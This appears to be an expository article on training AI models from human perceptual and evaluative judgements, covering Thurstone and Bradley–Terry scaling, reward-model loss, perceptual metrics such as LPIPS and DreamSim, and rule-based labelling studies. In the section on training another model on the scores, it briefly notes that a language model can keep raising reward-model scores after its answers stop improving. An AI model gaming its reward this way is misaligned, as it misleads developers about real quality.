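# Perceptual and evaluative human judgements as training targets

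## Two kinds of human judgement and how models are trained on them

Developers train many AI systems on human judgements, which are people's answers to questions about images, sounds or text. These judgements are of two broad kinds. A perceptual judgement is a report of how things look, sound or compare to the senses, for example that two photographs look alike or that a recording has a hiss. An evaluative judgement is an assessment that something is better, worse, helpful, harmful, right or wrong. Either kind can supply a training target, the quantity a model learns to predict or to increase. The methods for the two overlap so much that the same code will usually run on both, with no error message when the data do not suit the method.

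Two datasets show how close the overlap is. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) showed online workers a 64-by-64-pixel patch of a photograph and two distorted copies of it, one perhaps blurred and the other noisy. The workers picked the copy closer to the original, taking about three seconds on average. Each record contains the original patch $x$, the distorted patches $x_0$ and $x_1$, and the choice $h$, which is 0 or 1. The researchers collected about 484,000 such judgements.

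The other dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), is about chatbots. People read a conversation and two candidate replies from two different language models. For each pair, three to five people said which reply was better and by how much, and justified their choice in a sentence or two. The dataset has just over 40,000 such pairs, and more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. Without the strength of preference, a record has the same four parts as before: conversation, first reply, second reply and choice. A developer can fit both datasets with the same loss function, which gives the number that training is meant to reduce.

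The two kinds of judgement differ mostly in the question the rater answers. "Which is closer to the original?" is about appearance, while "Which is better?" calls for an appraisal, so the rater, or whoever wrote the rater's instructions, has to decide what counts as good.

Four properties of the answers matter when deciding whether to train on them. Agreement is how often different raters give the same answer to the same item. Stability is how often one rater gives the same answer when shown the item again. Dependence on context is how much the answer changes with things other than the two options, such as the instructions or the items shown just before. The fourth is whether the question has a correct answer that someone could check without asking another rater.

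The two datasets do not show a clean split in which perceptual judgements do well on all four and evaluative judgements do badly. Neither distorted patch is the correct choice in any sense a computer could verify. Similarity also depends on context. Zhang and colleagues ask whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle, and the answer depends on whether people are thinking of colour or shape. They used small patches partly to reduce this problem, since a patch with no recognisable object gives people fewer kinds of similarity to choose from.

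Evaluative questions sometimes include something that can be checked, such as whether a program runs. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how developers of mathematical systems build preference pairs automatically, with a correct solution as the preferred answer and an incorrect one as the rejected answer. Most preference data are less strict. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often only the better of the two, and both may be wrong.

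The meaning of "better" can also depend on the instructions raters receive. Wang and colleagues told the people who compared programs to consider readable comments and good coding style as well as correctness. A model trained on only those comparisons identified the better program 54.8% of the time on the coding part of JudgeBench, a benchmark where only correctness counts and guessing would score 50%. The researchers suspect that the mismatch in criteria caused the low score. If so, the comparisons were a poor target for training a model to judge correctness, even though the raters followed their instructions.

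### Ways of asking

The format of the question settles some of these matters before any rater sees an item.

A same-or-different question is the strictest format. Zhang and colleagues used one to check their main task. Viewers saw two image patches for one second each, with a quarter-second gap between them, and said whether the patches were the same. The experimenter knows whether the second patch was distorted, so every response is right or wrong. Psychologists use this kind of test to find the just noticeable difference, the smallest physical difference that people detect at a set rate. The test has no close counterpart for values, because there is no known correct answer to whether two replies are equally good.

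In a two-alternative forced choice, such as the patch task, the rater must pick one of two options. The format is quick and works for either kind of judgement, but Zhang and colleagues concede that even in the perceptual case, people can consciously decide which aspect of similarity to attend to. This makes it somewhat more subjective than the same-or-different test. Raters who find the two options equal must also still pick one, and their answers look the same in the record as any others.

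Odd-one-out questions ask raters which of three items fits least well with the others. In taste testing, two of the three samples are often physically identical, so there is a right answer. When all three items differ, there is no right answer, and raters choose which attributes to compare because the question doesn't name any.

On a rating scale, people score one item at a time. The scale might run from 0 (bad) to 10 (excellent) for image distortion, and Lambert gives a five-point version for chatbot replies, from "very poor" to "excellent". People use these numbers inconsistently, though ratings look more informative than choices because each item gets its own number. Prashnani, Cai and colleagues (2018) give this inconsistency as their main reason for collecting comparisons in *PieAPP*. Lambert reports that language-model developers also commonly train on relative rankings, with ratings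 as a supplement.

Asking annotators how strongly they prefer one reply to another falls between asking for a choice and asking for a rating. Wang and colleagues offered six options, from the first reply being much better to the second being much better, with no option for a tie but a separate way to reject both replies. Lambert describes a five-point scale that includes a tie and an eight-point scale that does not. In some early work with the eight-point scale, developers discarded the strength of the preference and trained only on the choice.

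Preference strengths need careful interpretation because one workforce's "much better" may not equal another's. In the English-language parts of the data that Wang and colleagues collected, ratings clustered around "better" on either side, while in the multilingual part they clustered around the middle of the scale. Different companies recruited the raters for the English and multilingual data. The researchers think one company may have trained its raters to give firmer verdicts, though easier prompts in the multilingual part could also explain the difference.

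### The latent scale

A model that will score new items needs numbers, but comparisons only record which item people chose. Researchers usually solve this with a latent scale, which assigns each item an unobserved number so that differences between the numbers predict the choices.

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone sought to explain why people who compare the same two weights several times sometimes change their answer. He proposed that an item does not make the same impression every time. A weight's apparent heaviness varies around a most common value, and the spread of that variation is its "discriminal dispersion". Each time, the person picks whichever weight seems heavier, so their answer changes often when the two most common values are close together and hardly ever when they are far apart.

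If the impressions follow a normal distribution, the distance between two items is

$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

Here $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the scale values, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the dispersions. $x_{12}$ is the share of judgements in favour of item 1, expressed in standard deviations of the normal curve, so a share of 50% gives 0 and a share of 84% gives about 1. $r$ is the correlation between the two impressions. It is positive when, for example, a judge in a generous mood thinks better of both handwriting samples. It can be negative because a very fine sample may make its neighbour look worse.

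The full formula has too many unknowns for routine use, so Thurstone set out five cases with progressively stronger assumptions. The simplest, Case V, assumes that all dispersions are equal and the correlation is zero. With the dispersion as the unit of measurement, the law becomes $S_1 - S_2 = 1.414\,x_{12}$.

Thurstone meant the law for both kinds of judgement from the start. The paper's examples include grey values, lifted weights and the excellence of handwriting, and Thurstone later applied the law to the seriousness of offences, as *The Measurement of Value* recounts. The law can cover all of these because its formula contains no physical quantity. Thurstone noted in *Three Psychophysical Laws* that it therefore has no objective criterion for whether a judgement is correct. It uses proportions of similar judgements, not correct ones, so a good fit shows that people's choices are orderly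 but not whether they are right.

Two of Thurstone's assumptions matter when applying the law to values. The first concerns groups. The law applies fundamentally to one observer who judges each pair many times, so using it on a group in which each person judges each pair once requires assuming that impressions are also normally distributed across the group. Thurstone thought this probably safe for weights and less certain for handwriting or English composition, and called it safe only if the group "is not split in some curious way with prejudices". The second assumption is that the scale measures one thing. Thurstone (1929), in *The Measurement of Psychological Value*, compared describing a person by a single measurement to describing a table by the number of its legs. Heaviness is plausibly one attribute, but the quality of a chatbot's reply combines accuracy, clarity, tone and length, which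 raters may weight differently.

Most developers now use a close relative of Case V, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the Bradley–Terry model each item has a positive strength $p$, and the chance that a judge prefers A to B is $p_A/(p_A + p_B)$. Write each strength as $e^{s}$, divide top and bottom by $e^{s_A}$, and the chance becomes a function of the difference in scores alone:

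$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

This S-shaped curve is the logistic function, usually written $\sigma$ (unrelated to the $\sigma$ used for dispersions above). Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The gap is 1, and $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 1/1.368 \approx 0.731$, so the model predicts that people choose A 73% of the time. Scores of 7 and 6 give the same prediction. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. With suitable rescaling, the logistic curve stays within about one percentage point of Thurstone's normal curve, so the choice between them is mostly a matter of convenience.

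Prashnani and colleagues applied this model to image distortion. Their scores measure error, so a lower score means the image is closer to the original, and they flip the sign to account for this. In one example, the two distorted images have errors of 2.541 and 0.520. The gap of 2.021 implies that 88.3% of people will choose the second image, and 88% of the people the researchers asked did.

Only the differences between scores affect the predictions, so adding a constant to every score changes no prediction, and the scale has no natural zero. Prashnani and colleagues set one by giving the undistorted original an error of 0. They note that each original has its own scale, so it makes no sense to compare a distorted image of a cat with a distorted image of a bridge. Reward models, which developers train on human judgements to score another model's outputs, have the same limitation. Raters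 compare replies to the same prompt, and those comparisons alone do not determine how a good reply to one prompt should score against a good reply to another.

### The loss function

To turn the Bradley–Terry model into a training procedure, a developer replaces the fixed score of each item with the output of a neural network. For a chatbot, Lambert describes the standard recipe: take a language model and add a small layer that converts its final internal state into one number, $r(x, y)$, the score of reply $y$ to prompt $x$. Call the reply that the rater chose $y_c$ and the rejected one $y_r$. The model's probability for the choice that the rater actually made is $\sigma(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r))$. Training adjusts the network to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which is the same as making this loss small on average:

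$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

If the network scores the chosen reply 1 point higher than the other, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the two equally, the loss is 0.69, and if it scores the chosen reply 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31. Each training step raises the chosen reply's score relative to the other's, and the push is strongest where the network was most wrong.

This is logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of inputs. Here the outcome is whether the rater chose A, and the input is the difference between the two items. Seidler, Campbell and Simpson (2025) give an almost textbook perceptual example in *Structured Uncertainty Similarity Score (SUSS)*. SUSS is a perceptual metric, a function that predicts how different two images seem to people. It computes four component scores for a pair of images, covering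 structure at three scales and colour, and takes their weighted sum. Seidler and colleagues fit the weights with the same loss used for reward models, applied to image patches instead of replies. They put the difference between two SUSS scores through the logistic function and compare the result with the human choice.

Some perceptual metrics modify or replace this loss. Zhang and colleagues also trained LPIPS with cross-entropy, but used a small extra network to convert the two distances into a probability. When their two raters disagreed about a patch, they set the target to 0.5. Prashnani and colleagues kept the logistic function but minimised the squared difference between the predicted and observed share of votes. *FoMo* (2026) uses no human triplets and assigns a distance to each pair of images separately, which allows comparisons between pairs that share no original.

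The loss does not distinguish individual uncertainty from disagreement between people, which matters a great deal for values. Suppose 100 people compare A and B and 73 choose A. A network with enough freedom to fit the data will learn to score A about 1 higher than B. It will learn this gap whether all 100 people find the choice hard and each would pick A about 73% of the time, or 73 of them would always pick A and the other 27 would always pick B. The first case is Thurstone's noisy observer, which is a reasonable guess for two faintly distorted patches. The second is the split group that Thurstone set aside. It may be nearer the truth for two replies to a question about abortion, and a single score per reply cannot represent it.

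### Training another model on the scores

A perceptual metric becomes a training signal when a developer uses it to grade another network's output. For example, to train a network that sharpens blurred photographs, the developer blurs a photograph, has the network restore it, measures the perceptual distance between the result and the original, and adjusts the network to shrink that distance. Seidler and colleagues tested SUSS this way on imaging tasks and found that training was stable and the results competitive.

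To train a language model with a reward model, a developer has the language model answer many prompts, scores each answer with the reward model, and uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. Wang and colleagues did this to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta. Training with the reward model from their English-language data raised its score on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, from 62.4 to 87.0. Its score on MT Bench, which another language model grades, rose from 8.29 to 9.24.

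Although the two uses share a loss function, they differ in whether there is a reference to match. The sharpening network is trained to match an original, and once its output does, there is no distance left to reduce. A reward model scores answers without such a reference, and its scores have no fixed maximum, so the language model can keep raising them after its answers have stopped improving.

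## How perceptual judgements became a working training target

By 2018 many developers were training image-generating networks with "perceptual losses". They fed a generated image and the original into a second network, already trained to classify photographs, and measured how much its internal activity differed between the two. This worked well, but it was unclear how closely these differences matched human judgement. Zhang and colleagues collected their 484,000 judgements to find out, then used them to train a metric called Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS).

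### Collecting the judgements

The researchers distorted most of the image patches in their dataset, BAPPS, themselves. They applied 20 common distortions, such as blur, noise and compression, alone or in combination, and ran other patches through 96 small neural networks that leave artefacts typical of such networks. They also collected the output of real systems that enlarge images, sharpen video, add colour or create extra video frames. They kept this output out of training and used it to test whether a metric works on kinds of error that its training data did not include.

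Small patches helped by limiting the kinds of similarity that people could consider. A 64-by-64 colour patch consists of about 12,000 numbers and a full photograph has far more, so the same number of judgements covers a larger share of possible patches than of possible photographs. Developers of image-generating networks were also computing their losses patch by patch, so a patch metric suited their methods.

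Zhang and colleagues collected only two answers for each training comparison and five for each test comparison. For training, they used their budget to cover more patches rather than to collect more answers per patch. This is sensible when disagreement is mostly noise, because it averages out over many items, but two answers would reveal very little about how people divide on a contested item.

The workers did the task online, so the researchers could not control their screens or lighting. They therefore hid comparisons with an obvious answer among the real ones, such as a patch with a little noise against one with a lot. About 90% of workers got at least 14 of the 15 hidden checks right. These checks catch people who click at random or misunderstand the task. The researcher must know the answer in advance, so an evaluative task can include such checks only for cases where the answer is obvious.

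### From network activity to a distance

An image classifier of this type processes an image in layers. Each layer has many channels, and each channel responds to one kind of pattern at every position in the image. To compare two patches, LPIPS takes the activity in several layers, scales it to unit length at each position, subtracts one patch's activity from the other's and multiplies each channel's difference by a weight. It then squares the results, adds them across channels, averages over positions and adds up the layers:

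$$d(x,x_0) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{i,j} \left\lVert w_l \odot \left(\hat{y}^{\,l}_{ij} - \hat{y}^{\,l}_{0,ij}\right) \right\rVert_2^2$$

Here $l$ is the layer, $H_l$ and $W_l$ are its height and width, and $i,j$ is a position within it. $\hat{y}$ and $\hat{y}_0$ are the scaled activities for the two patches, and $w_l$ contains one weight per channel. If the scaled activities at some position differ by 0.3 in a channel with weight 1 and by 0.1 in a channel with weight 2, that position contributes $0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.13$.

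With every weight at 1, the formula uses the classifier's features unchanged. In the simplest version of LPIPS, the human judgements affect the distance only through these weights. There are 1,472 of them for the network VGG and 1,152 for AlexNet, a smaller network. Zhang and colleagues did not allow negative weights, because a larger difference in a feature should never make two patches count as more alike. After training, about half of the weights for AlexNet were zero.

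### How much the features already predicted

No metric can score 100% on BAPPS, because raters disagree. A metric's score on each comparison is the share of raters who chose the same patch. If four out of five people chose the first patch, a metric that also picks it scores 80%. A person who picks the first patch 80% of the time has an expected score of $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$. The expected score for one rater predicting another's answers is the human ceiling, which averages 73.9% over the six test sets.

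A metric that always picked the majority answer would score above the ceiling. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (Severo, Theis and Ballé, 2023) lists the majority score for each test set, and these scores average about 80%.

Guessing scores 50%. Plain pixel error scored 63.2%, and two older hand-designed metrics, SSIM and FSIM, scored 63.1% and 63.8%. The features of three image classifiers, weighted equally and not yet trained on similarity judgements, scored between 67.0% and 68.9%. Networks that had learned without human labels, for example by reassembling scrambled images, did about as well. A network with random weights scored only 64.3%, so the features needed some training, though not necessarily on similarity judgements.

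The classifier features may not have been necessary either. Severo and colleagues built a metric without any training data. For each pixel, it finds the weights that best predict nearby pixels from their own neighbours, then compares two images by comparing those weights. Its scores on the six test sets average 68.4%, about the same as the unmodified classifier features, although LPIPS and this metric can each be used to find failures in the other. So for small distorted patches, much of what people perceive follows from the structure of the image, and human judgements are needed only as a correction.

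Zhang and colleagues also checked the forced-choice answers against their same-or-different test by scoring the metrics on both. On the second test, a good metric should give the smallest distances to the patches that people mistake for the original. Across metrics, the scores on the two tests correlated at 0.93, which is useful evidence that the forced-choice question was measuring something real. This correlation does not show that an individual rater's answers on one test predict that rater's answers on the other.

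### Adjusting a few weights or retraining the network

The researchers tried three ways of training on the judgements. They learned only the channel weights, retrained a whole classifier starting from its existing weights, or trained a network from scratch. These are the scores, in per cent, for two of the three networks:

| | AlexNet, training distortions | AlexNet, real systems | VGG, training distortions | VGG, real systems |
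|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features left alone | 76.8 | 65.0 | 75.7 | 62.6 |
| Channel weights learned | 78.7 | 65.3 | 79.4 | 64.1 |
| Whole network retrained | 80.6 | 64.3 | 81.4 | 64.0 |
| Network trained from scratch | 80.2 | 65.2 | 80.8 | 64.6 |
| Human ceiling | 82.6 | 69.5 | 82.6 | 69.5 |

Retraining the whole network worked best on the kinds of distortion used in training and came close to the human ceiling. On real systems, all three networks scored lower when fully retrained than when only their channel weights were learned, and retrained AlexNet also scored lower than AlexNet with its features unchanged. Learning the channel weights improved 11 of the 12 scores on real systems (three networks on four tasks each).

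This is probably because a large network has enough freedom to learn the peculiarities of the training distortions, while a thousand or so weights can only reweight features that already work broadly. But the differences are small. On real systems, the retrained networks trail the channel weights by a point or less, though VGG trained from scratch beats VGG with learned channel weights. These results alone would not justify a general rule against retraining.

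They do justify testing on material that differs from the training data, because a developer who tested only on the training distortions would have chosen the retrained network every time.

### Whole images

LPIPS became the most widely used perceptual metric, but because it works on patches, it misses changes in layout, pose or content. In *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) used whole images instead. They made 100,000 triplets with an image generator, each containing a reference image and two variations on the same subject, and asked people which variation was more similar to the reference.

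Fu and colleagues wanted judgements that were automatic and shared by everyone, so they collected answers in ten rounds and dropped a triplet as soon as anyone disagreed. They kept only triplets with at least six unanimous votes, which left 20,019. They also included hidden checks in which one of the two options was the reference image itself, and discarded all answers from the roughly 20% of participants who failed at least one.

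The finished metric, DreamSim, predicts 96.2% of the human choices in this dataset. The features it started from, taken from three large vision models, already scored 90.8% before tuning. These scores are not comparable with those of around 70% on BAPPS, because Fu and colleagues removed every triplet on which their raters disagreed. This filtering makes the training target clean but limits it to easy cases, so the data don't show how people choose when two images are about equally similar to the reference.

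For training, Fu and colleagues used a hinge loss. If $g$ is the amount by which the metric puts the chosen image closer to the reference than the rejected one, the loss is

$$L = \max(0,\; 0.05 - g)$$

A gap of 0.02 in the right direction gives a loss of 0.03, and a gap of 0.05 or more in that direction gives a loss of 0. By contrast, the logistic loss used for reward models keeps falling as the gap widens.

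DreamSim also refines the earlier result about retraining by comparing three ways of tuning the vision models. Adding a small trainable network on top brought the combined score to 93.4%. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small extra matrices alongside them, brought it to 96.2% while tuning only about 0.67% as many parameters as each model has. LoRA also gave better results than retraining all the weights. It can change how the network processes an image internally, not just at the end. Like the channel weights of LPIPS, LoRA leaves most of the original network as it was.

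Training on these triplets improved DreamSim's match with human answers on BAPPS and worsened it on a dataset of everyday objects called THINGS. Fu and colleagues suggest that people making quick judgements attend more to appearance than to the kind of object. If so, there is no single human sense of similarity for a model to learn, and training it on one kind of similarity question can reduce its accuracy on another.

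### Everyday objects

THINGS covers 1,854 objects with one photograph each. It has 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements, almost all on different sets of three objects. The 1,854 objects can form more than a billion such sets, so the judgements cover less than half a per cent of them, and a model has to predict the judgements for the rest.

Picking the odd one out amounts to picking the two objects that are most alike. If $S_{ij}$ is the similarity of objects $i$ and $j$, the usual model of the choice extends the Bradley–Terry formula from two options to three:

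$$P(\text{$k$ is the odd one out}) = \frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}} + e^{S_{ik}} + e^{S_{jk}}}$$

If the three similarities are 2, 1 and 1, the model predicts that 58% of people will choose the object outside the most similar pair as the odd one out. Random guessing is right a third of the time, and the human ceiling on THINGS is about two thirds.

Better image classifiers do not reliably predict these judgements better. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) reports that larger classifiers were more accurate but did not consistently match human similarity judgements more closely. Günther, Marelli and Petilli (2023), in *The challenge of representation learning*, found much the same with ratings and reaction times. They compared 26 vision models, and the best overall match came from a layer of GoogLeNet, a 2015 network that classified 66% of test photographs correctly, while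 newer models reached almost 80%. Günther and colleagues speculate that a classifier has to focus on fine details because it is penalised as much for confusing two species of salamander as for calling a salamander a toaster.

*Human alignment of neural network representations* describes another light adjustment, a linear transformation of a network's features learned from THINGS, which substantially improved the match with human answers. The improvement carried over to two other datasets, in which people had arranged images by similarity instead of picking the odd one out.

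Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, turned this into a way of training other models, called AligNet. They froze a large vision model, the "teacher", and learned a linear transformation of its features from THINGS. A penalty kept the transformation close to a uniform rescaling, so that images with similar features in the original model stayed close together. Each set of three images has only one human answer, so the researchers used a statistical model of all the choices to estimate how likely each answer was, then trained the transformation to match those probabilities. The transformed teacher predicted 61.7% of held-out human choices, against a ceiling of 66.7%.

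Next they used the teacher to label new images. They grouped the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, by the teacher's similarities and drew sets of three, with two images from one group and one from another. For each set, the teacher's output was the probability of each image being the odd one out. Finally, they trained several "student" vision models to reproduce these probabilities, with a penalty for large changes to the students' original weights.

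The student models were tested on new odd-one-out answers from 473 people. On sets drawn from broadly different categories, training raised the students' agreement with the majority answer from between 36% and 57% to between 66% and 69%. One person agreed with the majority of the others 62% of the time. The majority answer is an average, and a model trained on many people's answers can predict an average better than one person's idiosyncratic choices do, so the higher score does not mean that the models perceive similarity better than people. On finer distinctions within a category, the students remained below the human level.

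After training, the students' uncertainty also began to track how long people took to answer. On the broad categories, the correlation rose from almost zero to about 0.5. The students became better at other tasks too. Their accuracy improved in 32 of 40 cases when they had a single labelled example per class, and rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on a set of deliberately difficult photographs.

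The results are a good argument for starting with a modest amount of human data and a strong existing model. But the student models learn from the teacher's guesses about human judgements, so any systematic error in the teacher carries into every label. Muttenthaler and colleagues also acknowledge that their models ignore context and assume that everyone judges similarity the same way.

### Which models match people best

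If most of the match with human judgement comes from the starting features, the choice of starting model matters a great deal. Starting models are hard to compare because they usually differ in design, size, training data and training objective all at once. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) varied only the objective in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*. A discriminative objective trains a network to name what is in an image, and a generative one trains it to recognise which images are likely to occur. The researchers trained 11 versions of a type of network that can do both, ranging from purely discriminative to purely generative.

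The networks were tested on six comparisons with people, including BAPPS, judgements of how glossy a surface looks, and whether a model identifies objects by shape or texture. On all six, networks trained on a mixture of the two objectives matched people best, and the best mixture was often close to even. This partly explains why classification accuracy is a poor guide to similarity with humans. But the result applies to one family of networks, and the best mixture varied between tests, so it does not identify a model that developers should always start from.

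Other work from 2026 models context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) uses odd-one-out choices made in the presence of a context image. In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) trained a metric called TPIPS on a million judgements of similarity in a named aspect, such as colour or pose. Even the strongest general-purpose vision-language models often disagreed with people on these judgements, and fine-tuning narrowed the gap considerably, so human similarity data is still needed.

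### Which is closer, and by how much

All of these metrics learned from raters who said which image was closer or which was the odd one out, but were not asked by how much. But when a developer trains another network on a metric, the size of the distances matters as well as their order.

Serrano-Lozano, Ceylan and colleagues (2026), in *UniSlider*, had a practical reason to care about this. They built an image editor with a slider that runs from the untouched photograph to the full edit, and they wanted equal movements of the slider to produce equal visible changes. Their training objective requires the distance from the original to grow in proportion to the slider setting $s$:

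$$D(x_{\text{original}}, x_s) = s \cdot D(x_{\text{original}}, x_{\text{full edit}})$$

$D$ is the DreamSim distance. If DreamSim ranked images correctly but got the sizes of the differences between them wrong, the image at the halfway setting could look barely changed or almost finished.

To test DreamSim and other metrics for this purpose, the researchers made 15 scenes and edited each in one way, such as turning it to winter, at four strengths. Fifteen people saw an original with two edited versions and said which had changed more. The researchers repeated nine pairs for each person and excluded anyone who answered the repeats differently. They used the 538 answers to calculate a Bradley–Terry scale of perceived change for each scene, then compared it with each metric's distances.

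The comparison used Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two sets of numbers plotted against each other form a rising straight line. DreamSim reached 0.862 and TPIPS 0.859, while pixel error reached 0.740 and a comparison of colour histograms 0.513. Serrano-Lozano and colleagues conclude that metrics that rank edits correctly also come close to measuring their size.

The correlations are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they appear, because Pearson correlation can be high even when distances don't grow in proportion. Suppose four edits fall at 1, 2, 3 and 4 on people's scale, and a metric gives them distances of 1, 4, 9 and 16. The metric's step from the third edit to the fourth is more than twice its step from the first to the second, yet the correlation is 0.98. Comparing the steps directly is a better test for a developer who needs them to be equal.

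The human scale is also indirect because it comes from forced choices. The gap between two edits reflects how reliably people could tell which was stronger, which may differ from how much stronger it looked. When everyone agrees that a very strong edit changed the image more than a subtle one, their answers put no upper limit on the gap. Four strengths give six pairs per scene, so each pair had only about six answers on average.

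Some independent evidence supports putting images on a single scale. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) reanalyses the image comparisons that Prashnani and colleagues collected, using 4,800 pairs with 40 answers each. It concludes that, once the difference in scores is accounted for, models of perceptual choice may not need to allow for some pairs being harder to compare than others. This does not show that a score gap twice as large looks twice as large.

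DreamSim's information about size probably comes mostly from the vision models it started with, together with the need to get thousands of orderings right at once. A Bradley–Terry scale gets its gaps from vote shares, but DreamSim's training data contain only unanimous votes, and its loss ignores any gap above 0.05. A reward model trained on single choices between replies may not inherit similar information about size.

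More direct evidence comes from people who used the finished sliders. Serrano-Lozano and colleagues had 25 people make 881 comparisons among seven editing methods and say which slider spread the change more evenly. UniSlider's estimated win rate was 83%, against 62% for the next best. The methods differ in more than their metric, so the result can't be attributed to DreamSim alone, but its distances were evidently good enough to train on.

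DreamSim did not always measure the requested change. In one example, an editor instructed to inflate a ball also changed its colours. Early on the slider, a white patch turned red while the ball stayed flat. DreamSim counted the colour change as progress, so the step had the correct size according to the metric, although a person would see no inflation. A metric such as TPIPS could in principle measure only the requested change, but with 14 billion parameters it needed too much computation for an interactive editor.

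## Deciding what a question asks and what would make an answer correct

Before training on raters' answers, a developer needs to know what would make an answer wrong. Someone can check whether a recording contains a click by inspecting the recording, and whether a post breaks a website's rules by rereading the rules. It is less clear how anyone could check whether a photograph is beautiful, other than by asking more people.

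To place a question, write it out exactly as the rater will see it, then ask:

1. Is there a physical fact that settles the answer?
2. Would a rater with different values but the same senses answer differently?
3. Could a written rule settle the answer?

A physical fact determines the correct answer in Zhang and colleagues' same-or-different test. For other questions, correctness depends on whether the question is about an image file or about what people can see in it. A viewer who misses faint compression artefacts in a photograph is wrong about the file, but a researcher measuring how visible the artefacts are should record that miss without correcting it.

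A question is at least partly evaluative if two raters who see and hear equally well, know the same things and read the question in the same way would still answer it differently because they care about different things. The raters have to be alike in these other respects because raters often disagree for reasons other than values, such as one thinking of shape and another of colour.

Comparing real groups of raters helps, but groups rarely differ only in their values. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which non-Black annotators were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Their attitudes may explain this, but so may unfamiliarity with the dialect, which can lead someone to misread a friendly remark.

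A written rule settles a question if people who disagree about the subject would reach the same answer by applying it, and if the developer accepts that answer as an answer to the original question. Without the second condition, a rule could settle almost any question by replacing it with a different one. For example, a developer could define a beautiful photograph as one with the horizon in the upper third. Raters would agree closely about which photographs qualify, but they would no longer be judging beauty.

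Applied to seven common questions, the procedure gives these results:

| Question | Physical fact? | Do values change the answer? | Could a rule settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this image contain a distortion? | Yes, given the original | No | Yes, but the fact already does |
| Which image is more similar overall? | No | Rarely | Only by naming an aspect, such as colour |
| Does this speech sound natural? | Only for faults such as clicks | Sometimes, for example over accents | In part |
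| Is this image beautiful? | No | Yes, if values include taste | No |
| Is this reply helpful? | For some parts, such as whether code runs | Yes | In part |
| Is this content harmful? | For some of its effects | Yes | Yes, for a stated policy |
| Is this act morally wrong? | Only for the facts of the case | Yes | It settles whether the act breaks a code |

The question about distortion is the only perceptual one with an answer that someone can look up. The question about overall similarity is also perceptual, but it has no such answer. Most of the other questions are partly perceptual and partly evaluative.

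Much of judging speech naturalness is perceptual, like judging similarity. Listeners with quite different values will notice the same robotic rhythm. But a synthetic voice with a strong regional accent may sound unnatural to someone who thinks that people ought to talk like newsreaders. Knowing whether a person or a machine produced the recording doesn't settle whether it sounds natural, because a nervous person reading aloud can sound stilted and a good synthetic voice may not.

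Helpfulness is the quality that most mixes factual, perceptual and evaluative questions. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a plan to lose ten kilos in a month. A rater can check the calorie arithmetic, but how easy the reply is to follow depends on the reader, and whether the chatbot should have argued against the plan depends on how the rater weighs the person's safety against their right to decide. If the rater only records which of two replies is better, the record doesn't show how these considerations contributed to the choice.

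Judgements of harm combine predictions about what will happen with a view about which outcomes are bad. Röttger and colleagues cite a comparison of eight countries in which people differed strongly over how harmful sexually explicit language is, but people in all eight considered support for mass murder or human trafficking very harmful. High agreement on an item may therefore mean only that the raters share the relevant values, not that the judgement is perceptual.

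### Splitting a mixed question into facts

One way to handle a mixed question is to have raters report only the facts and a computer apply the rule. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether this gives the same verdicts as asking people directly. For *Judging facts, judging norms*, they wrote four fictional codes: a dress code for an office or school, a school meal policy, a pet code for an apartment building and guidelines for an online forum.

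Each code listed three features, and an item with any one of them violated the code. A dog broke the pet code if it was large, poorly groomed or aggressive-looking. A meal broke the school policy if it was high in sugar, contained a significant amount of fried food or had less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables. The dress code prohibited high skin exposure, clothes with text or images, and short shorts or skirts. The forum guidelines prohibited threats, obscene language, and negative comments about characteristics such as race or religion.

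For each code, the researchers chose 2,000 photographs or comments in which at least one of the features was arguably present. Some raters saw only the three features, not the code, and said whether each was present. The researchers worked out from their answers whether the item was a violation. Other raters read the code, said whether the item violated it, and then marked the features that justified their verdict. Twenty people labelled each item in each of these ways, which gave 40,000 violation labels of each type per code. Including a further group described below, 3,373 people took part. All lived in the United States or Canada and found the work through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and nobody labelled under more than one set of instructions for the same code.

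Asking raters whether something is a violation should logically give the same result as working it out from the features they report, but raters found fewer violations when asked directly. For meals and dogs, the share of raters whose answers amounted to a violation was 15 to 20 percentage points higher when worked out from the features. For clothing and comments, the difference was less than 8 points.

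The difference varied a lot between items around these averages. It was statistically significant for 37.8% of meals but only 3.5% of comments. Significant differences were most common on contentious items, which the researchers defined as those with at least 20% disagreement among the labels worked out from features. The difference was significant for 63% of contentious meals.

Part of the gap could arise because errors on individual features accumulate. If a rater has a 10% chance of wrongly marking each of three absent features, and these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false mark is $1 - 0.9^3$, or about 27%, and one false mark is enough for a violation. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the raters who gave verdicts also marked 11 of the 12 features less often.

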